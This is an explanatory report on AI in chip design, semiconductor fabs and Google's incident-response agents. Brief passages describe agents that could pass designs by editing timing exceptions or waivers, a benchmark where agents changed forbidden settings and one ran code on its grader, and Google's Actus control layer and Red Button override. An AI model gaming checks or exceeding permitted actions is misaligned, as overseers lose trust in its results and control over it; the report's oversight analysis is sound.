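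*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) says that the new agents, despite their differences, "all answer to older tools". An agent can rewrite the adder repeatedly, but an ordinary simulator still runs the tests and an ordinary timing tool still adds up the delays. Their results, such as a delay of 1.05 nanoseconds, don't depend on how the agent explains its design.

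An AI agent might be able to make a chip design pass its checks by changing what the checks cover. Engineers tell a timing tool to ignore paths that no real signal will use, and one wrong entry on that list can hide a real failure. They also sign waivers for violations they consider harmless. If an agent is allowed to edit that list or the waivers, a pass means much less. It is safer to let agents change the design but leave the pass criteria to people.

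### A processor from 219 words

The start-up Verkor has come closest to fully automating a chip design. devtake reports that its agent, Design Conductor, took a 219-word specification for a small processor and within twelve hours wrote the RTL and produced a full physical layout. The processor, VerCore, handles one instruction at a time through a five-stage pipeline, and devtake compares its performance to a 2010 Intel Celeron's.

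This covers nearly every stage of a project, which OpenAI does not claim for Jalapeño. But VerCore was unusually easy to automate. It uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, so a language model could learn from many published examples, and anyone can compare the result with public simulators. VerCore has no floating-point arithmetic or virtual memory. The agent laid it out with ASAP7, a research kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, and no factory can make a chip from such a layout. The files are ready for tape-out, as devtake calls them, only in the sense that the agent completed the usual steps.

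In November 2026 OpenAI reported similar work with GPT-6 Astra, which improved existing RISC-V cores and designed one from a specification. It also described its models' circuit optimisations for Jalapeño as expert-level, and said the same approach was producing significant gains on AMD's hardware. The Jalapeño circuits are stronger evidence of practical use because they are in working chips.

For other start-ups, there is so far more evidence of funding than of finished chips. ChipAgents closed a $50 million funding round in February 2026, bringing its total to $74 million, according to a notice in I-Connect007's *Siemens Accelerates Integrated Circuit Design and Verification with Agentic AI*. The round shows that investors expect demand for such agents, but it doesn't show how many chips designed with them have reached a factory. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's Goldie and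 Mirhoseini, does not seem to have announced a finished chip.

### When the design and its tests share a mistake

The adder's specification doesn't define the output when the sum exceeds the permitted maximum of 255. If the inputs are 200 and 100, the true sum is 300. One reasonable circuit stops at the maximum and returns 255. Another wraps round, like a car's mileage counter, and returns 300 − 256 = 44. Suppose the customer wanted 255 but the agent assumed wrapping.

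If the same agent writes the tests, it will probably make the same assumption and record 44 as the right answer, so the circuit will pass. Even testing all 65,536 pairs of inputs, which a computer can do for a circuit this small, doesn't reveal the mistake. For 32,640 of those pairs, nearly half, the sum is above 255 and the circuit gives an answer the customer did not want. Every test still passes, and coverage is 100% because it measures which situations the tests reached, not whether the expected results are right.

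Chip companies have traditionally reduced this risk by having one engineer write the design and another write the tests. Suppose each engineer independently misreads 5% of requirements. Both will then misread 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, so in a specification with 1,000 requirements, at most two or three mistakes would get past the tests. If one agent misreads 5% and uses the same reading for the design and the tests, about 50 mistakes would get past. To do as well as the two engineers, the agent could misread only one requirement in 400.

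This example overstates how independent real engineers are, since a badly written sentence can mislead both in the same way. But it shows why a more accurate agent is only part of the answer, because the number of shared mistakes depends on both how often the design is wrong and how often the tests repeat the error.

Commercial products already write both chip designs and the tests for them. Cadence's ChipStack does this, and Rallies' *Synopsys Unveils Ansys-Integrated AI Chip Tools and 2× Faster Verification Platforms* describes a Synopsys workflow that does the same. Synopsys's verification agent also reads the design while it plans the tests. This helps it find parts of the circuit that no test has reached, but also makes it easier for the agent to copy the circuit's behaviour into the tests' expected results.

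Buying the two agents from different companies might not keep them from making the same mistakes either. Burke reports that all three vendors built their latest agents on Nvidia's AI software. Synopsys's verification agent uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, and if another vendor's design agent used the same model, both could misread a sentence in the same way.

AI-written checks have also contained errors. Synopsys' *Advancing Chip Design with AI* describes an earlier tool that Microsoft's chip team used to write assertions, formal statements of how a circuit must behave. Most were about 70% functionally accurate, according to unnamed industry experts. Today's models are surely better, but an engineer still has to find the incorrect assertions.

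### How designers catch such mistakes

The most direct safeguard is an independent reference model, a simple program that calculates the right answers. Someone who has not seen the RTL writes it from the specification. In this example, that person would have to decide what 200 + 100 should give, and might well ask the customer. An agent could also list its assumptions for an engineer to approve. Reviewing the list takes much less time than reviewing all the agent's code.

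Equivalence checking is stronger but has a narrower use. It proves mathematically that two versions of a circuit give the same output for every possible input. If engineers trust a multiplier and AI makes it smaller, the check can show that the new multiplier still gives the same results. Optimising arithmetic circuits, as OpenAI's models did on Jalapeño, is therefore one of the safer design tasks to give to AI, although equivalence checking can't find a mistake that was already in the trusted version.

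Engineers also test the tests by putting deliberate errors into a design and counting how many the tests catch. This exposes tests that check too little. It would not expose the adder's mistake, because the tests would count the wrong answer as correct.

Running real software on an emulated chip before tape-out has a better chance of catching the bug. If a photo program used the adder to brighten a pixel from 200 by 100, the pixel would turn nearly black instead of white, and someone would notice. But emulation is slow, and it tests only the situations the software happens to create.

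The last check is made on the manufactured chip. Shan and colleagues watched Jalapeño run language models in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models scored about as well on a set of school maths problems as they did on Nvidia's chips, which provided an independent reference because OpenAI's agents had not designed them. A serious arithmetic error would probably have lowered the scores, but a rare one might not have. OpenAI had taped out the chip by then, so repairing a circuit would have required a new version.

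### A chip for AI to program

Jalapeño is only partly an example of AI designing the chips it runs on. People chose the architecture, and Broadcom did much of the work of turning it into silicon. The models improved some of the circuits while running on Nvidia's GPUs, as Shan and colleagues point out. By June 2026, Jalapeño samples were running a version of OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, in the laboratory. Jalapeño's successor, which OpenAI described in August as deep in development, would be a fuller example if models running on Jalapeño helped to design it.

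AI may have taken over more of the programming than of the circuit design. Each new family of models needs new kernels, and OpenAI built its Jalapeño chip so that AI could write them. Within two months, its engineers used a coding agent to get three open-weight models running well on the chip, although the original plan had not included them. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts.

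Because kernels are software, OpenAI could in principle return to the human-written ones at any time, but the chip would run more slowly. Some of Jalapeño's kernels run to about 3,000 lines, and Shan and colleagues note that the chip's memory system relies on fetching data at the right moment, which is hard for people to reason about. They expect the coding agent to do most of that work. OpenAI says it made the chip predictable for human programmers as well, but it could still end up with hardware that its engineers can program correctly but only AI can program efficiently. Engineers could then replace an AI-written kernel that gave wrong answers, but OpenAI would need more chips to serve the same number of users.

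## Automation in chip factories

After tape-out, a fab builds the chip layer by layer on silicon wafers, which usually takes a few months. Fabs automated most of this work long before they used machine learning, which now adjusts some of the machines and helps choose which wafers they process next. Two of the biggest memory makers, Samsung and SK hynix, want AI to run far more of their factories by 2030.

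### How a fab runs

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon that becomes dozens or hundreds of chips. Machines, which the industry calls tools, coat the wafer with a film, print a pattern on it, etch away the unwanted parts and measure the result. The factory repeats this cycle for every layer. Wafers travel in lots of up to 25.

*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) describes why chip production is hard to coordinate. Each batch of wafers, called a lot, goes through hundreds of steps and keeps returning to the same kinds of tool, so lots at early and late stages compete for the same machines. Some tools process several lots together, and any tool can break down. At the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries, a single step can take from five minutes to 12 hours, according to IndustryWeek's *How GlobalFoundries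 Tames AI For Real Gains* (2026).

An automated chip factory can take a lot, or batch of wafers, through a processing step without anyone touching the wafers or choosing what to do with them. When an etching tool finishes a lot, dispatching software compares the lots waiting for that tool and picks one. A vehicle on ceiling rails fetches the lot's sealed carrier and lowers it to the tool. The tool's computer loads and runs the recipe, a list of settings such as temperature, gas flow and duration. The factory's central software, the manufacturing execution system (MES), then records that the lot has finished the step and looks up its next one.

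All of this can work with ordinary software. Chavet's *AI Role in MFG*, a 2023 presentation from the memory maker Micron, lists the manufacturing execution system (MES), recipe management, statistical control, scheduling and dispatching as parts of Micron's automation. GlobalFoundries has used its dispatching software for over two decades. Engineers wrote the recipes and rules, and the software applied them.

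### Adjusting a recipe between runs

A tool's behaviour changes as it ages, so the same recipe gradually produces different results. Fabs correct for this with run-to-run control, which adjusts the recipe after each run based on the latest measurements.

Take a tool that deposits a film, with a target thickness of 100 nanometres (nm). The controller uses a simple model:

thickness = 2 nm per second × duration + offset

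The offset stands for whatever makes the tool deposit more or less than expected. The controller starts by assuming that it is zero, so the first run lasts 50 seconds. The film measures 104 nm, which means that the offset in that run was 4 nm. The controller doesn't trust a single measurement completely, so it uses a smoothing weight of 0.5:

new estimate = 0.5 × latest offset + 0.5 × old estimate

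This gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 nm. To reach 100 nm with an offset of 2, the next run has to last (100 − 2) ÷ 2 = 49 seconds. If the true offset stays at 4 nm, the error halves with every run:

| Run | Duration | Thickness | Offset in this run | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 s | 104 nm | 4 nm | 2 nm |
| 2 | 49 s | 102 nm | 4 nm | 3 nm |
| 3 | 48.5 s | 101 nm | 4 nm | 3.5 nm |
| 4 | 48.25 s | 100.5 nm | 4 nm | 3.75 nm |

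With a weight of 1, the controller would have hit the target on the second run. But if the 104 nm reading had been a measurement error and the true offset were zero, a weight of 1 would have cut the second run to 48 seconds and produced a 96 nm film, whereas a weight of 0.5 would have produced a 98 nm film. Engineers choose the weight according to how noisy the measurements are.

This is closed-loop control without any AI, and an engineer can check it by hand. It works less well in a fab that makes many different products, because each new product starts with little history. In a conference talk for Siemens, Jayaram (2024) identified this problem, along with the film that builds up between maintenance sessions, and proposed machine learning as a remedy. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, already uses machine learning for process control. NVIDIA (2026) reports that TSMC condenses hundreds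 of thousands of process parameters from thousands of steps into inputs for its models. NVIDIA says this significantly reduces process variation but gives no figure.

### Predicting measurements

The controller in this example measured every run, but *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) explains that fabs typically measure only a sample of wafers because physical measurement is slow and expensive. In virtual metrology, a model learns from the measured wafers how the tool's sensor readings relate to a property such as film thickness, then predicts that property for the unmeasured wafers.

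In December 2022, SK hynix began using Panoptes VM, a program that predicts wafer measurements, on its film deposition tools. The program was made by Gauss Labs, a company SK hynix had invested in. By early 2024 it had made predictions for more than 50 million wafers, or over one a second, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs*. SK hynix also used the predictions in its process control to adjust how the tools treated later wafers. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0* reports that this reduced process variability by about 29% and raised the yield, the share of chips that work, by an unspecified amount. These are the companies' own figures, but this is one of the clearest examples of a learned model in a production control loop.

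The main danger is that the model's predictions drift as the tool does. If they become 1 nm too high, the controller will hold the predicted film thickness at 100 nm while the real films come out at 99 nm, and the control screen will show no problem. Only a physical measurement can reveal the error, so a fab that measures fewer wafers because the predictions have been accurate will take longer to notice it.

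SK hynix could go back to controlling its tools with sampled measurements, and the fab would keep running. But if the 29% figure is the reduction in thickness spread, going back would widen the spread by about 41%, and more chips might fail.

### Detecting faults

The traditional method of catching faults is statistical process control. Engineers set upper and lower limits for a measurement, and software raises an alarm when a reading falls outside them. If the limits were 97 and 103 nm, the first run in the table would have set off the alarm.

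Machine learning has gone further in inspecting images of wafers, because it is hard to write a rule for what a scratch or a stray particle looks like. At GlobalFoundries, people used to look through the images to rule out false alarms and sort the defects by type. They didn't classify wafers with five or fewer defects, since those passed inspection. The company's Singapore plant now uses Atlas, a system trained on millions of old scans. Atlas classifies every wafer with at least one defect, identifies the step that probably caused the defect and recommends a fix. Pradip Singh, the chief manufacturing officer, told IndustryWeek that people take about six months to become comfortable with the system. The third version of Atlas cut scrap by 20%.

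Atlas took over checking the worst wafers from staff and also began looking for small, recurring defects, which staff had never had time to do. If the plant switched it off, staff could probably resume their checks, but the plant would lose the early warnings from those small defects. TSMC also classifies defects with AI. Micron uses generative AI to create artificial images of defects, which makes its inspection models more accurate, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Micron's AI Transformation Journey*.

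### Choosing the next lot

Hand-written rules have long been the industry's standard way to dispatch lots, according to *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A typical rule scores each waiting lot, and the lot with the highest score goes first.

Suppose a rule ranks lots by how late they are and how badly the next tool on their route needs lots to process, each scored from 0 to 1. Lot A gets 0.8 for lateness and 0.2 for need, while lot B gets 0.3 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on lateness and 0.3 on need, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.48, so A goes first. If engineers swap the weights, A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.72, so B goes first. *Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues, 2025) reports that real rules have tens of such parameters, which engineers have to retune often as conditions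 change.

*Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built by the software company minds.ai with Micron, that has taken over this tuning in some of Micron's fabs. The fabs keep the scoring rule, but software trained with reinforcement learning sets its weights separately for each tool, depending on the work waiting there. Engineers couldn't do this by hand for hundreds of tools. They still decide what the software should aim for, such as more output or shorter production times.

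The team trained the software on nearly two months of real scheduling data and kept the last two weeks for evaluation. In the reported case, the software was rewarded for getting more work through bottleneck tools without more lots exceeding their queue-time limits, which matter because some wafers corrode or otherwise deteriorate if they wait too long between steps. It can change its settings once per shift, or twice a day.

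Micron handed over control to the software in stages. The software first ran in shadow mode, suggesting changes and predicting their results. Engineers then decided at each shift whether to follow the suggestions, and eventually the software ran by itself. On Google's scale this is roughly a move from L1 to L3, although a person could intervene between shifts.

Sood and colleagues report that the tools processed more wafers, with "virtually no downsides". Their chart gives the percentage gain for each shift, but uses zero for shifts with no improvement or a negative effect, when the tools went back to the engineers' default weights. This makes the claim hard to check, because a reader can't tell how often the software would have made things worse, or by how much.

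GlobalFoundries added software from minds.ai to its existing dispatching system to reduce tools' idle time between lots. The software predicts when a tool will finish and prompts the dispatching system to send the next lot. This saves little on a 12-hour process, but a tool that finishes a lot every half hour can lose five minutes each time. The company reported that a pilot on 100 tools at its plant in Malta, New York, raised productivity by 1.5%. It began a full rollout in Singapore in January 2025.

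In *About AI-Based Real-Time Dispatching as Compared to Optimized Scheduling in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Lendermann (2024) argues that such gains come from comparison with a weak baseline. Learned dispatching has beaten hand-written rules, but nobody has shown that it beats optimised scheduling, in which software plans several steps ahead across groups of tools. A dispatcher makes each choice separately, so it might start a furnace half full when two more lots are ten minutes away. A scheduler would take those lots into account. Lendermann thinks machine learning would be more useful for finding good schedules faster. He works for a company that sells scheduling software, but he is right that the comparison is missing. He concedes that schedules take time to compute and that a breakdown can make one unusable before it is ready.

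More ambitious designs have mostly stayed in simulation. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* reports cutting the time lots spent in a simulated fab by about 15.5%. Yeganeh and colleagues, one of whom works at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, trained a single program to choose lots directly for a whole fab. Separate code prevents any choice that would break a hard limit, such as the one on corrosion. The program improved throughput in realistic simulations, but the researchers say practical progress with reinforcement learning in fabs has been limited. One reason is that a choice's effect on the whole factory may become visible only after thousands of other choices, so it's hard to work out which ones improved the result.

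Micron and GlobalFoundries would lose little by switching off their learned software, since the old dispatching rules still run underneath it, but they need to keep those rules up to date. Sood and colleagues see an advantage in letting engineers concentrate on goals instead of the weights for each tool. But after a few years and several new products, the default weights could be badly out of date, and fewer engineers would remember how to tune them.

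### What the chipmakers say AI decides

TSMC's public claims are fairly narrow. Besides process control and inspection, they cover scheduling, where NVIDIA says faster calculations on its GPUs have notably improved productivity. This may be conventional optimisation on faster hardware, since the announcement doesn't mention a learned scheduler. TSMC is also exploring FabTwin, a virtual copy of a fab for testing where to put tools. The announcement gives no date for a fab without people.

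In October 2025, Samsung (2025) announced plans for an "AI Megafactory" with more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, in which AI would continuously analyse and optimise everything from chip design to quality control. The company is building digital twins, virtual copies of its fabs in which it can test changes before making them in the real fabs. It plans to extend the system to its site in Taylor, Texas. Nvidia called the digital twin "a significant step toward a fully autonomous fab".

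Samsung and TSMC both use Nvidia's cuLitho software to calculate the patterns for printing chips. Samsung reports a 20-fold gain in performance, while TSMC's gain is 20% to 50% in cost-effectiveness or production time. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Samsung's figure is for raw speed, while TSMC's accounts for the price of the hardware.

In March 2026, Samsung gave more detail on current use in its account of a conference talk (Samsung, 2026). It writes that AI detects equipment alarms and "supports" their resolution, enables instant corrective action in process control, and "recommends" tests when yields are poor. Only process control sounds like a closed loop, and the other two uses are closer to advisory mode. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026), which covers the same talk, describes a more autonomous system in which an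 "orchestrator" above the MES receives alerts, has other agents diagnose the fault and starts a repair at once, cutting recovery time to about a third. But Samsung's account treats the autonomous factory as a future aim, so the orchestrator probably doesn't yet run a whole fab.

At SK hynix, AI helps engineers make decisions about maintenance and defects. Do Seungyong, who leads the company's digital transformation, said this had cut the time for such work by more than 50%, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026). Taken together with the virtual measurements, this means SK hynix uses AI for both advice and direct control.

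Micron makes the strongest claims about what AI already decides. The programme for its SEMICON Taiwan keynote describes software that "autonomously" tunes scheduling parameters and a shift in the engineer's role from "manual integrator to objective-setter".

Intel's position is the least clear, because it does not seem to have published an account of which decisions AI makes in its fabs. The Executive Brief's *Hitachi and Intel plug AI into chip manufacturing* describes a joint project to find signals that predict poor yields or unstable equipment, so that staff can step in early. The AI's role in that project would be to advise staff.

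### Plans for fabs without people

SK hynix has said it wants an autonomous fab by 2030 to increase production. Do (spelled Doh Seung-yong in The Korea Times, 2026) told a conference panel that existing fabs have to produce more because demand for AI chips is growing faster than companies can build new ones. The company plans to use AI to control its overhead vehicles and to bring in mobile robots for tasks that still depend heavily on people. In June 2026, SK hynix described digital twins, which were still in development, as a foundation for this fab.

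In February 2026, Samsung announced that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, with robots to operate lines, move materials and assemble products (Samsung, 2026). The announcement doesn't promise a chip fab without people. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) reports that more specific goal, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews.

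Saleem links the plan to a labour dispute in which Samsung's chip workers threatened to strike and won a bonus of 10.5% of operating profit, worth around $400,000 each in 2026 for those in the memory business. Saleem interprets the plan as a way to weaken the union, but Samsung could want automation for the same reasons as SK hynix. Whatever the motive, the workers would lose bargaining power in the way *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) describes, though the dispute shows that they still had considerable power in 2026.

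The robots are at an early stage. Samsung's presentation showed a humanoid inspecting equipment, but in a video about the company's future plans. In November 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reported that the three rivals were working on common charging standards for mobile robots in fabs. Because they have yet to agree on these standards, they may struggle to run a fab without people within four years.

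Repair is probably the hardest job to automate. Singh said recovery times at GlobalFoundries vary because a technician with 20 years' experience may recognise a fault at once, while a new one has to search for it. In early 2026 the company was about to test an AI tool trained on five years of error logs. A technician enters the error code, and the tool suggests the most likely cause and a fix, which a person still carries out. Every new repair is added to the database. Singh expects the tool to take a couple of years to deliver its full benefit, about two percentage points more productive time. The company will also depend less on the memory of its most experienced staff.

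Some repairs also need a specialist from the company that made the tool. Saleem reports that Samsung has begun sharing live process data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, so they can diagnose faults remotely instead of sending someone to the fab.

### When TSMC's factory software failed

On August 3, 2018, someone at TSMC made a mistake while installing software for a new tool. When the tool joined the company's network, a virus spread from it to other tools and computer systems in Taiwan. SecurityWeek reported that it was a variant of WannaCry, which had infected more than 200,000 users the year before. PCrisk's *TSMC Suffers WannaCry Attack* reports that the virus reached both the tools and the automated transport systems because both ran on copies of Windows 7 without the latest security updates. The infected computers restarted over and over. TSMC denied rumours that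 hackers had attacked the transport systems, according to CDRinfo.

By two o'clock on Sunday afternoon, TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected tools and expected to restore the rest on Monday. Some tools were out of action for nearly three days, although certain fabs were back to normal much sooner. TSMC (2018) first estimated the cost at 3% of its revenue for the quarter and one percentage point of gross margin, then lowered the revenue figure to 2%. On quarterly revenue of about $8.5 billion, the revenue estimates amount to roughly $170 million to $255 million. Much of this revenue was delayed rather than lost, since TSMC expected to make up the shipments in the next quarter. The timing was still bad because the company was increasing production for Apple's next iPhones (Fortune, *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by Computer Virus*, 2018).

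Running the fabs manually would have failed, though TSMC's statement doesn't discuss it. A deposition tool can't run without its computer, because no technician could control the gas, heat and timing precisely enough by hand. Staff could have carried some lots between working tools, but they would have needed the factory's records to know which of several hundred steps came next and which recipe to use.

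The volume of work is another obstacle. If a large fab starts 100,000 wafers a month, or 4,000 lots of 25, and each lot makes 500 moves, the fab must handle two million moves a month, or about 46 a minute, day and night. Without automation, someone would have to choose the lot, carry it, load it and record it every time, while other lots waited past their time limits.

The virus did this damage to systems that used no AI. A fab can switch off a learned dispatcher and return to the old rules, but those rules run on the same kind of software that failed in 2018, and no manual method can replace it. TSMC's staff could only repair the computers and wait. Samsung is giving agents access to the MES, so their mistakes could also put that software at risk. If 60 suppliers can reach the tools remotely, Samsung will have to protect many more connections than the one through which the virus entered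 TSMC.

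## Google's agents for handling production failures

AI agents now do part of the on-call work that keeps services such as Search, Gmail and Google Cloud running. One of them, AI Operator, can change live systems without waiting for a person's approval.

### One outage, from alert to mitigation

On June 12, 2025, requests to many Google Cloud services began to fail. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the outage came from a feature that engineers had added on May 29 to Service Control, which checks requests against quotas. Google released the new code region by region, which normally exposes a bug before it reaches everyone. But the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. The code also lacked proper error handling and had no feature flag, which is a switch for turning off a single feature. When a policy change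 triggered the code, the failure also affected other companies' services, including Spotify, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*.

An engineer on call has to judge how serious a failure is, find the cause and stop the harm, but can leave the full repair for later. *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Google's timings for this outage. Engineers were assessing it within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. To mitigate it, they used a switch that disabled the faulty code. The switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40.

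An AI that found the cause instantly would have saved at most ten of those 40 minutes, which is one argument for letting agents act as well as advise. Diagnosis was probably faster than usual, though, because a worldwide outage gets many engineers' attention at once.

### Tools that inform the engineer

In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe several tools that leave the decisions to people. One of them, Detectr, looks for outages that ordinary monitoring misses. It collects complaints from social media, support tickets and forums, groups those that seem to be about the same problem, and writes a report for the team responsible. If a page loads but its payment button does nothing, the servers may look healthy, and complaints may be the first sign of trouble.

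AI Alert intercepts an alert before it reaches an engineer and spends about two minutes gathering context, such as recent software releases and similar past incidents. It can read data but not change anything, and it links each finding to its source so the engineer can check it. Incident Hypothesis then suggests one likely cause and ways to verify it. Investigation Dashboards show the most relevant evidence on one screen, using more than a hundred automatic troubleshooters that product teams built for their own services.

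Engineers can also work with Gemini from the command line. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated incident. An engineer approves restarting a job, but the restart fails. In the version published by Google Cloud, Gemini then finds that the job is the only one failing in its cell, a group of machines that Google manages together. The fault is therefore probably in the job's program or settings, and the engineer can stop investigating the rest of the cell.

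### What AI Operator does

AI Operator is meant to be the first to respond to an alert. It runs several investigations at once, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents, and can start other agents to look into a difficult part. Once it settles on a cause, it chooses a mitigation, such as moving traffic away from a faulty cell. It then waits for a set period and stops if the alert has cleared. Otherwise, it investigates again and makes a new plan.

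The engineer on call can follow AI Operator's reasoning, comment on any step and redirect the investigation. If AI Operator can't find the cause or the incident falls outside its limits, it hands the problem and its investigation history to a person.

Google places AI Operator at L2 on its L0 to L4 scale for critical operations, where an engineer has to approve the mitigation, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define "critical" or "minor" or report how many incidents fall into each group, so the share of failures that AI Operator handles without approval is unknown. The line between L3 and L4 is also a little unclear, because Google's definition of L4 includes trying another mitigation when the first one fails, and AI Operator already plans a fallback.

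### How Actus limits the agent

AI Operator sends requests to Actus, a separate control layer that checks them and carries them out, rather than running commands on the live system itself. Google also calls Actus an "Actuation Agent", which is confusing because its main checks are fixed rules that apply equally to requests from people and from AI.

Suppose five cells share a service's traffic and one develops a fault. To drain that cell, which means sending its traffic to the other four, AI Operator picks the drain tool from a list Actus provides. Actus turns the request into an exact plan. It confirms that the drain relates to an open incident, checks for conflicting actions already under way, and does a dry run, which predicts the effect of the change without making it.

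A drain that is safe at night can overload the remaining cells in the evening. Suppose each of five cells can handle 100,000 requests a second and receives 65,000 at night. Draining one raises the load on the other four to about 81,000 each. In the evening, when each cell receives 85,000, the same drain would raise the load to about 106,000, and the other four would begin to fail as well. Actus checks for spare capacity before a drain and should catch this.

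Two agents working on different incidents could cause the same problem at night if each started a drain. Either drain would be safe alone, but together they would leave three cells with about 108,000 requests each. Actus guards against this by checking for simultaneous actions and limiting the rate of changes across Google's systems.

If an agent asks to act at L3 and Actus finds elevated risk or something abnormal in the live system, Actus downgrades the request to L2 and holds the change until an engineer approves it. The risk assessment takes into account the time of day, other incidents and any software releases in progress. It may also depend partly on AI, since a companion post by Google engineers Stevan Malesevic and Christopher Heiser describes an AI system that assigns risk categories to past incidents for agents to use before they act.

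Each agent also has its own identity and receives permissions only when it needs them. An agent running under an engineer's account could do anything the engineer could, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that a single bad prompt might then bring down services worldwide. Separate identities let Google reserve some actions for people and trace every change to the person or agent that made it.

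Agents sometimes overstep their limits. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on repairing live software. In 448 of 3,000 runs, the agent failed after changing a setting that the task did not permit it to change. In an earlier version of the test, an agent exploited a flaw in the setup to run code on the system that graded it. A control layer like Actus could block many forbidden changes, but only if it has no similar flaw.

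Actus also can't verify the diagnosis. If AI Operator identifies the wrong cell as faulty, the drain may still pass every check, because there is an open incident and enough spare capacity. Draining a healthy cell might do little harm in itself, but the real fault would continue while AI Operator waited to see whether the drain had worked.

Actus has an emergency control called the Red Button. It is unrelated to the switch that Google also called a "red-button" in June 2025. Engineers can use it to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission everywhere, so that each change needs approval again. AI Operator should be unable to block the button, because the button is part of Actus and the agent can act only through Actus.

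A button that pauses a change meets only one condition for a real override. If the change stops halfway, an engineer may have to finish or reverse it. Google hasn't reported how often engineers have used the button, even in drills. The button would also have to work during an outage that affected Google's own tools. During an outage in June 2025, Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the system behind its status page was also affected.

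The companion post requires every agent to have an automated or manual backup. A manual backup depends on people who can still do the work, which fits poorly with Google's view that it doesn't have to preserve manual skills that don't scale.

### What Google's figures measure

Incident Hypothesis cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. Google measured this with an A/B test, comparing results with and without the tool, so this is probably the most reliable figure the company has published. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the number of incidents or a margin of error.

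Investigation Dashboards cut the time by roughly 44%, but only for "supported incidents". These are presumably incidents for which a product team had already built a troubleshooter, so they were probably familiar failures. If they made up a fifth of all incidents and normally took as long as the rest, the overall saving would be about 9%. It's also unclear what Google compared the dashboards with. The dashboards' anomaly detection produced 195% more findings than before, but a finding may be unrelated to the incident.

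The main figure for AI Operator is that it has run on "thousands of incidents". Google hasn't said how many of those incidents it resolved or how much time it saved. Google also hasn't published how often AI Operator's actions were wrong, the most important missing number, though Google stores a record of every run. The paper shows one failure, in which AI Operator misidentified the cause and failed to stop the harm. Another AI then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

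A shorter average time to mitigation would not show that an agent was safe. Suppose 100 incidents usually take 30 minutes each to mitigate. An agent mitigates 90 of them in 10 minutes each but makes the other 10 worse, so that they take two hours each. The average still falls by 30%, to 21 minutes.

Google could also publish how often engineers accept AI Operator's proposals at L2 without changing them. A low acceptance rate would be a clear warning, but engineers might also accept most proposals because they aren't checking them properly. Vladyslav Budichenko argued in a conference talk, *AI Agents for Incident Response*, that human approval of AI suggestions doesn't work for this reason.

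### How an agent earns more autonomy

New agents start at L2. Google moves them to L3 or L4 for particular kinds of incident after they have succeeded often enough in tests based on past incidents. To build the tests, an AI system called IRM-Analyzer reads chat messages, notes and typed commands, and reconstructs what the engineers did at each step.

Google grades the resulting data by quality. Software generates the Bronze labels, and human experts verify the Gold ones. Silver labels also come from software, but Google calibrates them against the Gold labels. Wrong labels distort an agent's score. If an agent chooses the right action 95% of the time but 10% of the Bronze labels are wrong, it will score only about 86%. If the agent tends to make the same mistakes as the labelling software, its score could instead be too high.

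Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and fixed rules grade the final action. The action counts as correct only if it matches the Gold answer exactly. An agent that proposes a rollback, for example, must also name the program and the version.

An agent can find the right fix for the wrong reason, so it makes sense to grade its reasoning separately. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 problems on live systems. Agents whose first diagnosis was wrong still stopped the failure in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some had matched a symptom to a familiar fix without understanding the cause, while others corrected themselves after their first attempt failed.

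Google requires a "statistically significant" success rate before it grants an agent more autonomy, but doesn't publish the threshold. To be 95% confident that an agent is wrong less than 1% of the time, for example, Google would need about 300 test incidents in a row without a mistake. It could collect 300 routine capacity problems fairly quickly, but a rare kind of failure might not occur 300 times in a decade. Pooling different kinds of incident would provide more data, but could hide a weakness in one of them.

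The Gold answers may also be less certain than their name implies, because they record what engineers did, which may not have been the best choice. An agent that finds a better mitigation would score lower for it. In *Agents in Action*, a talk about Google's agents, Peetz and Medrano Llamas say that remediation steps are difficult to codify and "sometimes opinionated". Google collects many of the Gold answers when an incident ends, by showing engineers a suggested record of the mitigation that they can accept, change or reject. A tired engineer may accept a slightly wrong record, and the software's mistake would then be treated as a verified answer.

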